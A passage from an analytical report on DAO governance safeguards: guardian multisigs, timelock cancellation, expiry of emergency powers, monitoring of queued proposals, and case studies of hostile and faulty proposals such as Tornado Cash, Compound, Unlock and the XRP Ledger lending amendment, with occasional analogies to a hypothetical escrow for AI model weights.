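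Members under the same government face a different limit. Suppose that in one case out of ten a court or ministry orders all seven members not to cancel, and that in the other nine they respond a little more often, so that each still responds 80 percent of the time overall. Then no threshold can give a success rate above 90 percent, not even a single signature, which almost guaranteed success when the members were independent. In the hypothetical escrow for AI weights, seven institutions in one country would face the same limit.

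Such a bloc can form on Lido's Emergency Committee, which can switch off Dual Governance if somebody finds a serious flaw in it. Four of its seven members can start emergency mode, and five can then carry out queued proposals or restore the old voting system. In 2026, three of the seven gave a Lido team as their affiliation, and the other four came from security organizations. If the three Lido members act together, they need only one more signature to start emergency mode, and they can block any action that requires five.

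Lido divided power further in its Tiebreaker Committee, which can resolve a long deadlock. It has three subcommittees of outsiders, drawn from the wider Ethereum community, from developers and from the operators of Lido's servers. At least two subcommittees must each reach their own quorum, so one group with a common interest cannot decide alone.

Outsiders can assess the members' independence only if they know who the members are. Aave's plan to withhold names would make it harder for attackers to target them, but it would also stop users from checking whether five of the nine work for the same company. Dotan and colleagues cite a real attack of this kind, the theft from the Ronin bridge (a system for moving tokens between blockchains), in which the attackers gained control of five of nine keys. Aave's guardian has the same threshold, but anyone who captured it could only cancel proposals,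 not take money.

SuperRare combines the two aims differently. Its token holders elect the multisig's members, and candidates have to prove their identity, so the DAO knows whom to sue if a member abuses the position.

### Does a guardian defeat the purpose of a DAO?

Every guardian brings the loss of decentralization that Pahari and colleagues see in a veto. At Venus, a lending protocol, the guardian cancelled a takeover proposal that had won most of the votes, but it could have cancelled a good proposal just as easily. Supporters of guardians reply that the power is narrow, that it expires and that voters can revoke it. These replies have some merit, but each depends on how the contracts work.

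The ENS DAO, which runs a system of readable names for Ethereum addresses, gave its guardian only the power to cancel. In its version of the timelock, an account needed the proposer role to cancel, but that role would also have let the guardian queue actions. The DAO therefore had the guardian act through a small contract that could only pass on cancellations. Four of the eight members of its Security Council had to agree to a cancellation.

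A guardian that can only cancel proposals can't steal anything, but it can block all of them. ENS DAO recognized that someone who took over the whole multisig could even cancel proposals to remove the council. The "proposer fight" in a timelock that administers itself is the same problem.

According to Maple Finance's *GovernorTimelock*, the canceller can remove ordinary proposals from the queue but not role changes. Only a separate role administrator can propose role changes, and these must also wait out a delay. If the canceller starts to block every ordinary proposal, the role administrator can appoint a replacement, and the canceller can't stop it.

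The drawback is that if a thief gains control of the role administrator's account, even the canceller cannot stop the appointments that the thief queues. The thief could replace the proposer, the executor and the canceller and then queue a theft. Users would see the changes coming and could leave.

An expiry date can end the power to cancel without the cooperation of those who hold it. The ENS DAO limited its council's power to two years, after which anyone can call a function that permanently disables it. A captured council could have blocked proposals only until then.

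Expiry can also leave a DAO unprotected by accident. The power of Compound's guardian expired on 17 February 2025, and Tally shows that nobody proposed to renew it until 26 March. Since a proposal takes about a week, Compound had no guardian for some six weeks. The power lapsed again that September for about ten days. In February 2026 voters extended the guardian's term to 28 February 2030, as Compound Foundation's *Extend Proposal Guardian Role for the Community Multisig* (2026) records. That prevents another lapse before then, but it removes most of the pressure to ask regularly whether Compound still needs a guardian.

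The ENS DAO had that argument in the summer of 2026, when its council's term was about to end. avsa.eth, in *[EP 6.49] [Executable] Renewal of the Security Council (Term 2)*, proposed another two years for the council with one change of member. The DAO's treasury was still large compared with the number of votes cast, so the danger that had led to the council remained. The proposal would also have let voters extend the term in future with a single vote, but the council could never have extended its own term.

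ENS DAO voters rejected the renewal of the Security Council, with 1.14 million votes for and 3.86 million against (ENS DAO's *[6.48][Executable] Renewal of the Security Council (Term 2)* (2026)). The DAO then elected a new council under stricter rules, which raised the threshold from four to five of eight, required members to sign a binding agreement, and added a procedure for removing anyone who acts outside the mandate. ENS (2026) reported on 20 July, four days before the old council's powers expired, that voters had approved the new council's powers.

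The council's expiry date gave voters a chance to demand better terms, which a permanent council would have had little reason to accept. But The Defiant's *ENS DAO Votes to Seat New Security Council* attributes the defeat of the first proposal to Nick Johnson, the protocol's co-founder, who also submitted the proposal that passed. If one person's votes can decide whether a council continues, a council that can be voted out is answerable mainly to that person.

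## How do watchers learn what has been queued?

A guardian can cancel a queued action only if somebody has noticed and understood it. All queued actions are public, but most timelocks store them in a form that few people can read.

### From a hash to a readable action

Compound's Timelock and TimelockController both identify a queued action only by its hash. A watcher can't recover the action from the hash, so the watcher has to find the matching entry in the public log and decode it.

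When a DAO queues a payment from its treasury in TimelockController, the log entry contains the address to call, the amount of ether to send and a string of bytes. The first four bytes identify the function, and the rest are its inputs. To decode the bytes as "send 100,000 tokens to this address", the watcher needs the called contract's published list of functions. The watcher then has to find out who controls the receiving address, which the blockchain doesn't record. If the operation is a batch, TimelockController writes a separate entry for each call, and the watcher has to read all of them because any one could be harmful.

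Watchers also have to build the list of waiting actions from the log, by collecting every entry for a queued action and removing any action since executed or cancelled. If the monitoring program loses its connection while someone queues an action, the list will omit that action and nothing will reveal the gap. Cuesta Cañada reports that, in Optimism's experience, monitoring often misses queued actions and attackers can trick it into missing them.

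Optimism's Timelock Guard therefore stores the full data of every scheduled transaction and keeps a list of those still pending. A single free query returns them all. The extra storage makes the contract more complicated, and copying the list takes a lot of computation if somebody floods the queue. But the contract doesn't use the list when checking whether a transaction may go ahead, so a flood can't jam the timelock that way.

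### Titles that don't match the code

Most voters read a proposal's description, not its function calls. The description is free text, and the voting contract doesn't compare it with the calls. Feichtinger and colleagues note that the proposal used to rob Beanstalk was described as a donation to Ukraine, and a hostile proposal at Unlock, a membership protocol, also had a misleading title.

An attacker can also rely on nobody reading proposals. The DAO of Synthetify, a protocol on the Solana blockchain, had been inactive since December 2022. Feichtinger and colleagues recount that an attacker bought more of its tokens than the three largest holders had, then submitted more than 20 meaningless proposals over two months. Each was open to votes for seven days, and only the attacker voted. In October 2023 the attacker submitted a proposal that withdrew the DAO's funds, and it passed without opposition.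 A longer window would hardly have helped, because the DAO had already ignored two months of warnings. Even active DAOs have few readers. In the 26 that Feichtinger and colleagues measured, an average of only five percent of all tokens were used to vote on recent proposals.

People who do take part usually rely on a website to translate the code for them, and the website can be wrong. From 30 April to 19 August 2021, a bug in Tally, one such website, turned votes against a proposal into votes in favor. Users signed these votes themselves, but the transaction data was so hard to read that they missed the mistake for more than three months. Feichtinger and colleagues found no evidence that the bug significantly affected any result.

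### Tornado Cash in 2023

Voters who read a proposal's code can still end up approving different code. Tornado Cash is a mixer, a protocol that pools deposits so that outsiders can't easily match them with later withdrawals. Its proposals are themselves smart contracts. According to Composable Security, a firm that reviews such contracts, a proposer has to publish the contract's source code and then submit the contract's address for a vote. If the vote succeeds, anyone can execute the proposal, and the governance contract runs the code at that address with its own powers over the protocol.

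In May 2023 an attacker submitted a proposal that closely resembled one voters had already accepted. According to Feichtinger and colleagues, the important difference was a function that allowed the proposal's contract to be destroyed. After voters approved the proposal, the attacker destroyed its contract and put different code at the same address, and the governance contract ran the new code. Blockworks' *Hijacker's Remorse in Tornado Cash Governance Tussle?* calls this a "bait and switch".

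The new code gave the attacker about 1.2 million votes against 700,000 legitimate ones, according to Rekt's *Tornado Cash Governance*. Fortune (2023) put the loss at more than $1 million, while OpenZeppelin (2023) put it at about $750,000, with $275 million at risk. Within a week the attacker proposed to hand control back, and the proposal passed by an overwhelming majority. The DAO probably recovered only because the attacker, who held most of the votes, allowed it.

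The voters had approved an address, and the code at that address then changed. The fingerprint in Compound's Timelock has the same gap, because it doesn't cover the code of the contract that the action calls. A longer delay wouldn't close the gap, because an attacker can switch the code just before execution.

An Ethereum upgrade in March 2024 blocked this method by allowing a contract to delete its code only within the transaction that creates it. But many contracts are upgradeable, so their owners can still change what the contracts do without changing their addresses.

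### Tornado Cash in 2026

Ethereum stores programs, called contracts, as bytecode, a compiled form that is hard for people to read. Developers can publish the source code, which a block explorer compiles and checks against the stored bytecode. A contract that passes this check is called verified.

In June 2026 researchers at L2BEAT, which assesses networks built on Ethereum, noticed a Tornado Cash proposal that pointed to an unverified contract. They considered this so unusual for the DAO that they advised treating the proposal as malicious for that reason alone. Protos' *Tornado Cash DAO faces 'malicious' governance attack, researchers warn* adds that the proposer's address had received its money only four days earlier, through another privacy protocol.

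The proposal was presented as introducing new fees and a "deflationary economic model". Pascal Caversaccio, a researcher at Security Alliance, said it would instead replace important addresses with lookalikes. One was the governance address, which held $23 million worth of TORN, the protocol's token. The replacement had the same first 15 characters. Caversaccio urged TORN holders to vote against the proposal.

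If he was right, someone had worked hard to deceive people who compare only the beginning of an address. Each character after the "0x" has 16 possible values, so matching even 13 of them takes about 4.5 quadrillion attempts on average.

Verified code would have made the proposal easier to judge, and its absence was a useful warning. But the DAO evidently enforced its requirement for verified code only by custom, since the proposal reached voters without it. Voters who follow that custom strictly can reject any unverified proposal without working out what it does. The custom wouldn't have protected them in 2023, when they could read the code but the attacker later replaced it.

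### Running the action before it happens

A simulation can help people who don't read code. Someone copies the current state of the blockchain to their own computer, runs the queued action there and lists every balance, permission and setting that changes. If a proposal described as a fee reform would empty the treasury, the transfer appears in the list. A simulation of the 2026 proposal should have shown that the governance address would change, if the tool displayed whole addresses or highlighted the differences.

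A simulation shows only what the action would do under the simulated conditions. Hostile code can check the date and do nothing harmful until the delay has ended, so watchers should also simulate the action with the clock set to the earliest execution time, and repeat the simulation shortly before that time arrives. In the 2023 attack, a simulation during the vote would have run the harmless version.

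The simulation also has to run on software that the proposer can't influence. Protos reports that in 2024 someone inserted malicious code into several copies of Tornado Cash's website, which then leaked users' deposit information. An independent check is needed for the same reason when the approvers are a few keyholders. Thieves robbed the exchange Bybit in 2025 after its signers approved a malicious transaction that looked ordinary on their screens. Cuesta Cañada argues that a timelock could probably have prevented the theft.

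### Who raises the alarm

Few depositors will simulate every proposal in every protocol they use. Most depend on someone else to watch the queue and warn them, often a company that does so for its own reasons.

In August 2026 Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange, reported that its security team had found a hostile proposal in a DAO with fewer than 48 hours left before it could take effect. The proposal targeted a treasury of about $1.2 million, according to Faridi (2026) in *Binance Security Team Intervenes to Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat*. The attacker could put it to a vote because the DAO required few tokens to submit a proposal. Binance warned the project and urged it to gather votes against the proposal. It also contacted other exchanges that traded the token, and they suspended deposits so that the attacker couldn't easily sell anything stolen. The voters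 rejected the proposal, and no money was lost.

Binance said that outside security firms had not flagged the proposal. Binance didn't name the project, so outsiders can't check this account or tell whether the project's own members had already noticed. The warning came while the DAO could still vote the proposal down. If the vote had already ended, the same 48 hours would have helped only someone with the power to cancel the proposal or depositors who could withdraw.

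A similar case from January 2024 gives some idea of how long it takes to warn the right people. BlockSec's *Phalcon 阻止掠夺性提案* (2024), a security company's account of its own monitoring system, describes a proposal to take 477 ether, then worth $1.2 million, from LootDAO. The system flagged the proposal at 13:51 on 5 January, and BlockSec tried to contact the project in several ways. It posted a public warning at 14:48 and met the main contributors online at 15:42. The proposal failed on 10 January, and the DAO then moved its funds to a safer account.

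Contacting the project took less than two hours, or about four percent of a two-day delay. But the alarm came immediately, in the middle of a Friday, and someone answered. The DAO then had more than four days to organize its votes.

Some protocols pay for monitoring. Hypernative's *The Bonk DAO Governance Drain* (2026) contrasts two nearly identical attacks. In July 2026 an attacker spent about $4 million on tokens to pass a proposal that took roughly $20.5 million from Bonk DAO. Months earlier, a proposal aimed at a token issued by Reserve, a Hypernative customer, was caught and voted down within 24 hours. Hypernative credits the difference to a service it sells, and two cases can't show whether Bonk DAO lacked a warning or enough votes to act on one.

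Relying on a single company is risky because it may have an emergency of its own. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published on 30 October 2026, estimated the impact of a breach of the company's systems at $6.3 billion.

Watchers who receive an alert may still not know whether anything is wrong. After the Bonk DAO proposal, COIN360 quoted an adviser to another crypto project who asked whether this was "just a functioning DAO". A simulation can show that a proposal sends the treasury to one address, but a person still has to decide whether the voters wanted that.

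### Approving the code itself

These checks don't help much if the code can change after people have looked at it. Ethereum lets a contract read the hash of the code at any address, so a voting contract could record this hash when someone submits a proposal and compare it again just before execution. If the hashes differ, the contract does not run the code. In the 2023 Tornado Cash attack, the hashes would have differed, so the attacker's replacement code would not have run.

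The comparison has to cover more than the approved contract, because if that contract calls a second one, an attacker can change the second and leave the first alone. Upgradeable contracts are harder to check, because an upgrade typically changes only a stored setting that points to the code the contract will run. The contract's own code stays the same, so its hash would still match even though the contract now does something different.

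DAOs can avoid much of this by following Compound's practice of writing each function call and its inputs into the proposal itself. If those calls go only to contracts that nobody can change, or that only the DAO's own timelock can change, any change has to go through the same queue, where watchers can see it. If a proposal calls an upgradeable contract that an outsider controls, the outsider can change what the call does without going through that queue.

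Even identical code can produce different results. An order to sell treasury tokens at the market price may be sensible when voters approve it but ruinous two days later if the price has collapsed. Reviewers can at least see that the outcome depends on the price and ask for a minimum.

Watchers must be able to prove that the action they review is identical to the one that will be executed, including everything it relies on that somebody else could change. In the hypothetical escrow for AI weights, the institutions holding the key shares would need the same kind of proof that the encrypted file contains the model the testers examined.

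## Have cancellation windows stopped hostile proposals?

Cancellation has stopped some hostile proposals, but few cases are documented. Most of the evidence comes from two studies that classify the same set of incidents, and several of the attacks failed without being cancelled.

### What the two studies counted

Feichtinger and colleagues collected 28 incidents on four blockchains by searching the web for papers, audits, news reports and social media posts, and by talking to experts. Not all were attacks. The list includes the bug on Tally's website and the time Binance delegated its customers' Uniswap tokens, which the company called an accident. Fourteen of the incidents involved control over a large number of governance tokens.

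Pahari and colleagues reviewed the same 28 incidents and classed 16 as governance attacks, meaning that a change in the governance mechanism would have prevented them. They left out incidents they blamed on careless voters or on flaws elsewhere in a protocol, and those that no voting rules could prevent, such as bribery. Six of the attacks exploited bugs in a voting contract. In the other ten, the attacker acquired tokens to win a vote.

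Five of these ten attacks failed, and Pahari and colleagues report that in each of the five, a trusted party could veto the proposal or refuse to certify it. They mention one successful attack, on Yuan Finance, where a vetoer existed, which implies that the other four successful attacks faced none. So attacks failed in five of the six cases where someone could block the proposal and in none of the other four.

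If the power to veto made no difference, the five failures would be spread at random across the ten attacks. All five would then fall among the six DAOs with a trusted party in only 6 of 252 arrangements, or 2.4 percent. This looks like fairly good evidence that a veto helps, but it depends on every case being classified correctly. If one of the five DAOs where the attack failed actually had no trusted party, the chance of a pattern at least as lopsided would rise to about 10 percent.

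Pahari and colleagues don't list the ten attacks, but they probably include the one on Indexed Finance, a protocol for managing portfolios of tokens, which is hard to reconcile with their account. The protocol had been in decline since a hack in 2021, but its timelock still held assets. Feichtinger and colleagues describe how, in November 2023, an attacker spent ten hours buying its governance token, proposed to take over the timelock, voted, and then sold the tokens. One of the founders appealed for votes against the proposal, which narrowly defeated it. Neodyme, a security firm, also credits the rescue to a very close vote.

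Six days later a second attacker made a similar proposal with more tokens, and this time there weren't enough votes against it. The community's remaining defense was a proposal it had submitted a day earlier, which would have handed the timelock to a contract that nobody controls, locking up the assets forever. Nobody wanted that outcome, so the two sides negotiated through messages attached to Ethereum transactions, and the attacker withdrew in return for about $10,000. The DAO gave control of the timelock to a multisig only after both attacks were over.

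### How the failed attempts ended

Feichtinger and colleagues summarize every incident on their list. Seven of them were attempts to win or influence a vote that came to nothing.

| Target | How the attempt ended |
|---|---|
| Venus, September 2021 | The developers cancelled the proposal after it had won its vote |
| MakerDAO, January 2022 | The alleged attacker returned the borrowed tokens after people noticed |
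| Compound, February 2022 | The proposal failed |
| Yam Finance, July 2022 | The team cancelled the proposal |
| BigCap DAO, September 2023 | The proposal failed |
| Indexed Finance, November 2023 | Voters defeated one proposal, and a payment ended the other |
| Kleros, December 2023 | The protocol's own court chose a counter-proposal |

Somebody with the power to cancel used it only at Venus and Yam. At Curve, an exchange protocol, an emergency committee cut off payments to a project that had gained too much influence over Curve's votes, but there was no queued proposal to cancel.

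Yam is the clearest success. An attacker submitted a proposal with a false description that hid a takeover of the $3.1 million treasury. Somebody alerted the team to suspicious activity, and the team cancelled the proposal. Feichtinger and colleagues don't say whether the vote had already ended, so the case shows that a veto worked but not that a delay after the vote was needed.

Pahari and colleagues found that a trusted party could have stopped the attack in all five failures. This is a weaker finding than that a trusted party actually stopped one. Where voters had already defeated the proposal, the veto was at most a backup.

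### Beanstalk: no time to object

A veto works only if someone has time to use it before the action takes effect. Beanstalk's emergency function let the proposal take effect immediately after the vote, so even a guardian watching at the time would have seen the vote and the theft at the same moment.

A delay after the vote would have left the borrowed majority in place, but a delay before counting each address's votes, like Compound's review period, would have defeated the flash loan because the borrower has to repay before the count.

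In October 2020, 18 months before Beanstalk lost its deposits, a project called BProtocol had already used a flash loan to help pass its own proposal at MakerDAO, the lending protocol that issues the DAI token. BProtocol wanted a faster decision and did no damage, and MakerDAO added safeguards.

### Compound: a delay, but nobody to cancel

Compound had a two-day delay in July 2024 but no longer had a guardian. Pahari and colleagues trace the attack through three proposals by Humpy, a large token holder, each for part of the DAO's treasury.

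| Proposal | COMP requested | Votes for | Votes against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 247, May 2024 | 92,000 | 95,865 | 710,978 |
| 279, July 2024 | 92,000 | 118,530 | 578,664 |
| 289, July 2024 | 499,000 | 682,191 | 633,636 |

The last request was worth about $25 million, according to Protos' *Compound DAO asleep at the wheel as $25M governance 'attack' passes*. All three proposals sent the tokens to a multisig or to a contract that the same multisig controlled.

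Pahari and colleagues linked 29 addresses to the votes in favor of Proposal 289. In late March these addresses held 853 COMP. Four months later they held about 682,000, most of it from centralized exchanges and 118,089 of it borrowed from Compound itself. People on the DAO's forum suspected a hostile buyer but put the holding at only about 325,000. About 82 percent of the votes in favor arrived in the last 34 minutes of voting, which left opponents almost no time to respond.

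The 710,978 votes against the May proposal would also have defeated the one in late July, but fewer opponents voted in the third round, possibly because they expected another easy victory. A rule that gave voters time to respond might have saved the treasury even without a guardian. Angle, Origin and Frax extend voting by two days if a proposal reaches its quorum late, and Lido accepts only votes against a proposal on the last day of voting. Pahari and colleagues think either kind of rule would probably have stopped the attack.

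After the proposal passed, there was a two-day delay before it could take effect, but nobody could use Compound's contracts to stop it during that time. A proposal to move control of the Timelock to a multisig needed its own vote and would have come too late. Depositors didn't need to leave, since the target was the treasury.

The time was still useful for bargaining. Both sides agreed to cancel the two proposals, and in return Compound would set up a program that paid part of the protocol's profits to people who locked up their COMP. This was much better than losing $25 million, but it was a concession to the attacker, who held a large amount of COMP and would receive some of the payments.

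None of the addresses associated with the attack voted in August on the new guardian.

### Unlock: a warning to leave

In November 2026 an attacker won a vote at Unlock, whose software sells memberships, subscriptions and event tickets. The attack took place on Base, a network of the same kind as Optimism. Coin Insider's *Unlock Protocol Warns Base Users to Revoke Approvals* gives most of the details.

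The proposal, submitted on 19 November, promised artificial intelligence tools for the DAO's administration. The DAO's website showed that the proposal contained three calls to a function named transferOwnership, each with the proposer's address as the recipient. Voting ended on 29 November with about 12.79 million UP tokens in favor and 8.25 million against. The proposal then entered the timelock and was due to become executable on 1 December.

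Unlock gave its users until 30 November to protect their money. It told members to revoke the permissions that let its contracts take payments from their accounts, because these can stay active even after a member disconnects from the website. It told people who run memberships through Unlock to withdraw the money in their contracts. According to Coin Insider, the immediate target was the treasury, and users' money would be in danger only if the attacker gained further control over the timelock.

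These instructions let users leave but did nothing to stop the proposal. Unlock Labs, the company behind the protocol, cannot bypass the DAO's votes, and neither Coin Insider nor later coverage mentions a guardian. The first response was to warn users to withdraw everything, which suggests there was no guardian.

The attack was probably avoidable in the same way as the one on Compound. Unlock DAO's *Governance overview* showed in May 2026 that the two largest delegates controlled 370 million and 19 million votes. Either delegate could have defeated the proposal alone, so unless they had lost most of those votes by November, neither can have used them against it.

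Turnout was nevertheless high for the DAO. A budget vote in June attracted 3.58 million votes (Unlock Protocol DAO, 2026), and the attacker's opponents alone cast more than twice that number but still lost. The budget put the whole treasury at about $63,600, which may explain why the larger holders took so little interest. Much of the treasury was in UP tokens, about 53 million in May. An attacker who obtained those would hold four times as many votes as had just won, and could use them in later proposals.

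What happened on 1 December is unclear. *Unlock Protocol Issues Security Notice on Base* (Basis Desk, 2026), a software-written article published that afternoon, reported the warning but no execution or loss. Unlock had not yet published its own account. Without one, we can't know how many users acted on the warning in the day or so they had, which would be the best available measure of how well exit works in a small protocol.

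### Yuan Finance: a veto that nobody used

The people who had deployed Yuan Finance's contracts could veto any proposal, a safeguard that Compound and, apparently, Unlock lacked. But Feichtinger and colleagues report that in September 2021 an attacker with four percent of the governance tokens passed a proposal that moved control of the protocol to the attacker's own contract. The attacker then created an almost unlimited number of tokens and exchanged them for about $280,000 in other assets.

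The deployers didn't veto that proposal, but they did use their veto to stop later attempts to empty the treasury. They had the same power throughout, so they had probably started paying attention.

At Indexed Finance, as in many DAOs, anyone could cancel a proposal whose proposer no longer held enough tokens. The first attacker sold their tokens before voting ended, so any Ethereum user could briefly have cancelled the takeover, but no one did. When anyone can cancel a proposal, it may be that no one feels responsible for doing so, especially in a protocol that most of its members have abandoned.

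### Venus: a veto against the majority

Venus's developers, like Yuan's, could cancel proposals. They cancelled one that would have created a group called Team Bravo and given it authority over the protocol's votes and finances. Voters had passed the proposal after its author promised governance tokens worth $29 million to those who supported it.

The payment is a good reason to doubt that the token holders chose the result freely. But companies also promise their shareholders money when they ask for votes, and it is hard to write a contract that distinguishes a bribe from a popular policy. The developers who made that distinction also had an interest in the result, because the proposal would have transferred authority to a rival group. Feichtinger and colleagues think the cancellation confirms that the original developers had outsized influence over the protocol.

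Yam's team had a similar conflict of interest. A few days before it cancelled the hostile proposal, token holders had voted online to allow tokens to be exchanged for a share of the treasury. The tokens traded at $0.11, and the exchange would have paid $0.25 each. The team called for a new vote, and the exchange became possible only after another proposal passed months later. The team was right to stop the theft, but it also delayed a payment that token holders had approved.

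In the hypothetical escrow for AI weights, a builder that could cancel the release would be in the same position as the Venus developers. It might have good evidence that the release was dangerous, but it would also benefit from keeping the model to itself.

### How much of the credit belongs to the veto?

Attacks failed more often in DAOs with a veto, but other differences between DAOs could explain this. DAOs that appoint a guardian probably also have members who follow proposals and can organize a vote quickly. Feichtinger and colleagues found that smaller DAOs tend to be more exposed, and small or abandoned projects are the least likely to have anybody on call. Some attacks on well-run DAOs would have failed even without a guardian.

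The record of failed attacks is also incomplete, because an attempt that voters reject leaves only a defeated proposal on a website, while a theft gets noticed when money goes missing. The Block's *DeFi lending protocol Term Finance loses an estimated $8.5 million* (2026), for example, covered a governance exploit from that August. The list of 28 incidents includes an attack from March 2024 but omits the attempt on LootDAO that January, which members voted down after a security company's warning.

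Because of the missing cases, the studies could understate what a veto achieves, if guardians often cancel hostile proposals without publicity, or overstate it, if voters in DAOs without a guardian often defeat such proposals. Compound is an example of how the studies could overstate it. Voters there defeated two of the three proposals without any guardian, and if the attacker had given up after the second, few people would now count either as an attack.

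An attacker who loses a vote can also try again. At Build Finance in February 2022, members spotted a hostile proposal in their chat channel and voted it down. The attacker moved the tokens to another address, made a second proposal the next day that nobody noticed, and took about $470,000. The study counts this as one successful attack, although voters had rejected the first proposal.

A cancellation window protects against repeated attacks better than voting alone. Suppose voters defeat nine out of ten hostile proposals. An attacker who tries three times then has a 27 percent chance of winning at least once. If a guardian cancels nine out of ten of the hostile proposals that pass, the chance falls to about 3 percent. The improvement is smaller when the guardian learns of proposals from the same inattentive community that failed to vote them down.

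### Attacks that nobody tried

A guardian's main effect may be to deter attacks, and deterred attacks don't appear in lists of incidents. Pahari and colleagues believe that a vetoer at Compound would have removed the incentive to make the proposal.

Their figures give little sign that a veto discourages attackers. By their account, six of the ten attacks (60 percent) were on DAOs where a trusted party could veto proposals, and 33 of the 48 large DAOs in their survey (69 percent) had such a party. If a veto strongly discouraged attackers, DAOs with one should make up a much smaller share of the targets than of DAOs in general. The comparison is rough because the incidents come from several blockchains and include many projects too small for the survey. Attackers also may not have known who could stop them.

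Deterrence should depend on what a failed attempt costs. An attack is worth trying if the chance of getting past the guardian, multiplied by the prize, exceeds that cost. The tokens used at Compound were worth roughly $34 million at the price implied by the $25 million request. If a failed attempt cost the attacker a tenth of that in fees and falling token prices, the attacker would need about a 14 percent chance of success to break even. Against a guardian that catches nine out of ten attacks, the attacker would lose money on average.

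Other attacks cost very little. *Attacker Spends $1,808 to Table Moonwell Governance Proposal Seeking Full Control* (Kelly) describes a March 2026 attack on the lending protocol Moonwell. For about $1,800, the attacker could submit a proposal whose contract already contained the steps needed to drain the protocol's money. If the prize were $1 million, a one-in-500 chance of success would cover the cost, and no guardian is reliable enough to deter an attacker at those odds. Small DAOs with cheap tokens must therefore expect to cancel each attack as it comes.

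Some DAOs have accepted more central control because they feared an attack. Gitcoin, which funds open-source software, was one of the seven DAOs that Pahari and colleagues considered open to an attack like the one on Compound. It has since put a multisig in charge of carrying out decisions. Gitcoin's *Treasury Protection & Governance Transition* calls this arrangement temporary and says that concentrating power this way permanently would be unacceptable. Because DAOs often add protection when they feel threatened, a simple comparison of DAOs with and without guardians could make guardians appear to attract attacks.

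Counts of bought votes also leave out attacks on the protectors themselves. In April 2026, a thief took over the administrative powers of the Security Council at Drift, a protocol on Solana, and stole about $280 million, according to Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026). The loss was larger than Beanstalk's, and the thief didn't have to win a vote. Drift's council had powers that gave a thief access to the money, unlike a guardian that can only cancel proposals.

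## Have such windows stopped changes that turned out to be faulty?

A change can also be dangerous because of an honest mistake. Faulty changes to the XRP Ledger and Ethereum have been stopped days or hours before they took effect. Both cases concerned the rules of a whole blockchain, which bind every user and program on it. These cases are closer to a release of AI weights than hostile proposals are, since the builder would presumably want the model to be safe and the danger would come from the model itself.

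### Approval that has to last two weeks

The XRP Ledger is a payments blockchain that dates from 2012. Engineers at the payments company Ripple write much of its software. An amendment is a change to how the ledger processes transactions. Validators, the servers that agree on which transactions are valid, vote on each amendment.

According to the ledger's documentation, *Amendments*, an amendment takes effect once more than 80 percent of the trusted validators have supported it for two weeks. Servers check the votes about every 15 minutes. Operators can change their votes at any time, and if support falls too low, the two weeks start again.

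Unlike a DAO with a timelock, the XRP Ledger doesn't need anyone with a separate power to cancel. An amendment must keep its approval for the whole window, so validators can stop it by withdrawing their votes. With 35 trusted validators, the number in late 2026, an amendment needs 29 votes, so any seven validators can block it, and fewer can if support isn't unanimous.

An amendment takes effect even if support drops at the check that completes the two weeks, and only another amendment can then disable it. A bug fix also needs its own amendment if it changes how the ledger processes transactions. A fault found the day after activation could therefore stay in the rules for at least two weeks, so validators have good reason to settle their doubts before activation.

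### The lending amendment

In 2026 validators voted on an amendment that would let people pool XRP and other tokens and lend them to vetted businesses. It depended on a second amendment, which creates the vaults that hold the pooled tokens. In *The Road Toward Mainnet*, Akinyele, head of engineering at Ripple's developer unit, RippleX, lists the checks that the two had already been through as a reason for confidence.

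| Date | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February–March 2025 | Audit of the vaults by Halborn, a security firm | 7 findings, 2 of them critical |
| October–November 2025 | Public contest with $200,000 in prizes | 94 distinct valid findings, 15 of them critical |
| February–April 2026 | First round of formal verification | Rounding errors, broken vault rules, and mismatches between specification and code |
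| March 2026 | 257 tests by XRPL Commons, a community organization | All passed |
| March–May 2026 | Attacks by an AI-assisted team | 7 confirmed bugs |
| March–May 2026 | Rewards for outside bug reports | A way for a vault's first depositor to cause a loss of funds |

XRPL Commons' *Why We Voted Yes on XLS-65* reports the group's perfect test score and its vote for the vaults. The group's tests had apparently missed the first-depositor attack, which developers fixed by June.

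Formal verification can find faults that tests miss, because a test tries only particular inputs, while formal verification proves mathematically that a model of the code has certain properties for every input. The place where a proof fails often points to the fault. But a proof covers only the properties somebody thought to state, and it applies to the code only as far as the model matches it.

The design was also still changing. A third amendment, which opened for voting on 30 September, would fix each vault's membership before lending begins and count interest only when borrowers pay it (Frances, 2026, *XRP News*).

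Support for lending passed the threshold on 27 November, so lending could have become active on 11 December. On 1 December XRP Ledger Operations, an account that posts for the network's operators, announced that the final round of formal verification had ended. "It found issues we want fixed and independently verified", the operators wrote, adding that no funds were at risk because nothing was active yet.

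Ripple withdrew its vote, and other validators followed. Validators also withdrew support for the vaults so they could vote on both amendments together after the repairs. CryptoPotato's *Ripple Withdraws XRP Ledger Lending Votes After Security Review* reports that both amendments had fallen from more than 30 votes to 14. Wise (2026), in *XRPL operators abort on-chain lending at the eleventh hour*, counted 12 votes for lending on 3 December and reported that the launch had been delayed into 2027.

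The operators did not say what the verification had found. Wise searched the public records of the ledger's software and found a rounding problem that could have left borrowers unable to repay their loans. A contributor had also reported that some checks on a lending pool's accounts were unfinished placeholders, but did not think anyone could exploit this yet. Either fault would be a good reason to wait, but nobody has shown that the operators acted because of them.

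Hussein Zangana, the ledger's director of community, who goes by Vet and changed his own vote, gave a slightly different account. According to CryptoPotato, he said validators had voted yes because they at first thought the findings wouldn't be too problematic. If so, they already knew about some of the problems when they approved the amendment, and the window gave them time to change their minds. It may also have made them more willing to approve it early, since they knew they could withdraw their votes.

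### Constantinople

Ethereum's developers postponed an upgrade called Constantinople in January 2019, about 32 hours before it was due. The waiting period was set in the software that runs Ethereum's nodes, the computers that keep copies of the blockchain, rather than in a timelock contract. The developers had programmed this software to switch to the new rules at block 7,080,000, which Jameson (2019), in *Ethereum Constantinople Upgrade Announcement*, predicted would arrive on 16 January. Everyone who installed the software had in effect queued the change on their own computer.

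The fault was in a rule that made it cheaper for contracts to change stored data. Ethereum charges for computation in units called gas. Many contracts pay people through a function that passes on only a little gas, which under the old prices was too little for the recipient's code to change any stored data. Under the new prices, that code might have been able to call back into the paying contract and alter its records before the payment was complete, which is called a reentrancy attack. Jameson's *Security Alert* (2019) gives the example of a contract in which two people agree how to split money they receive together. One of them might have changed the split during the payout and taken more than their share.

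Contracts of this kind were safe under the old rules, so their authors had made no mistake that an earlier audit could have caught.

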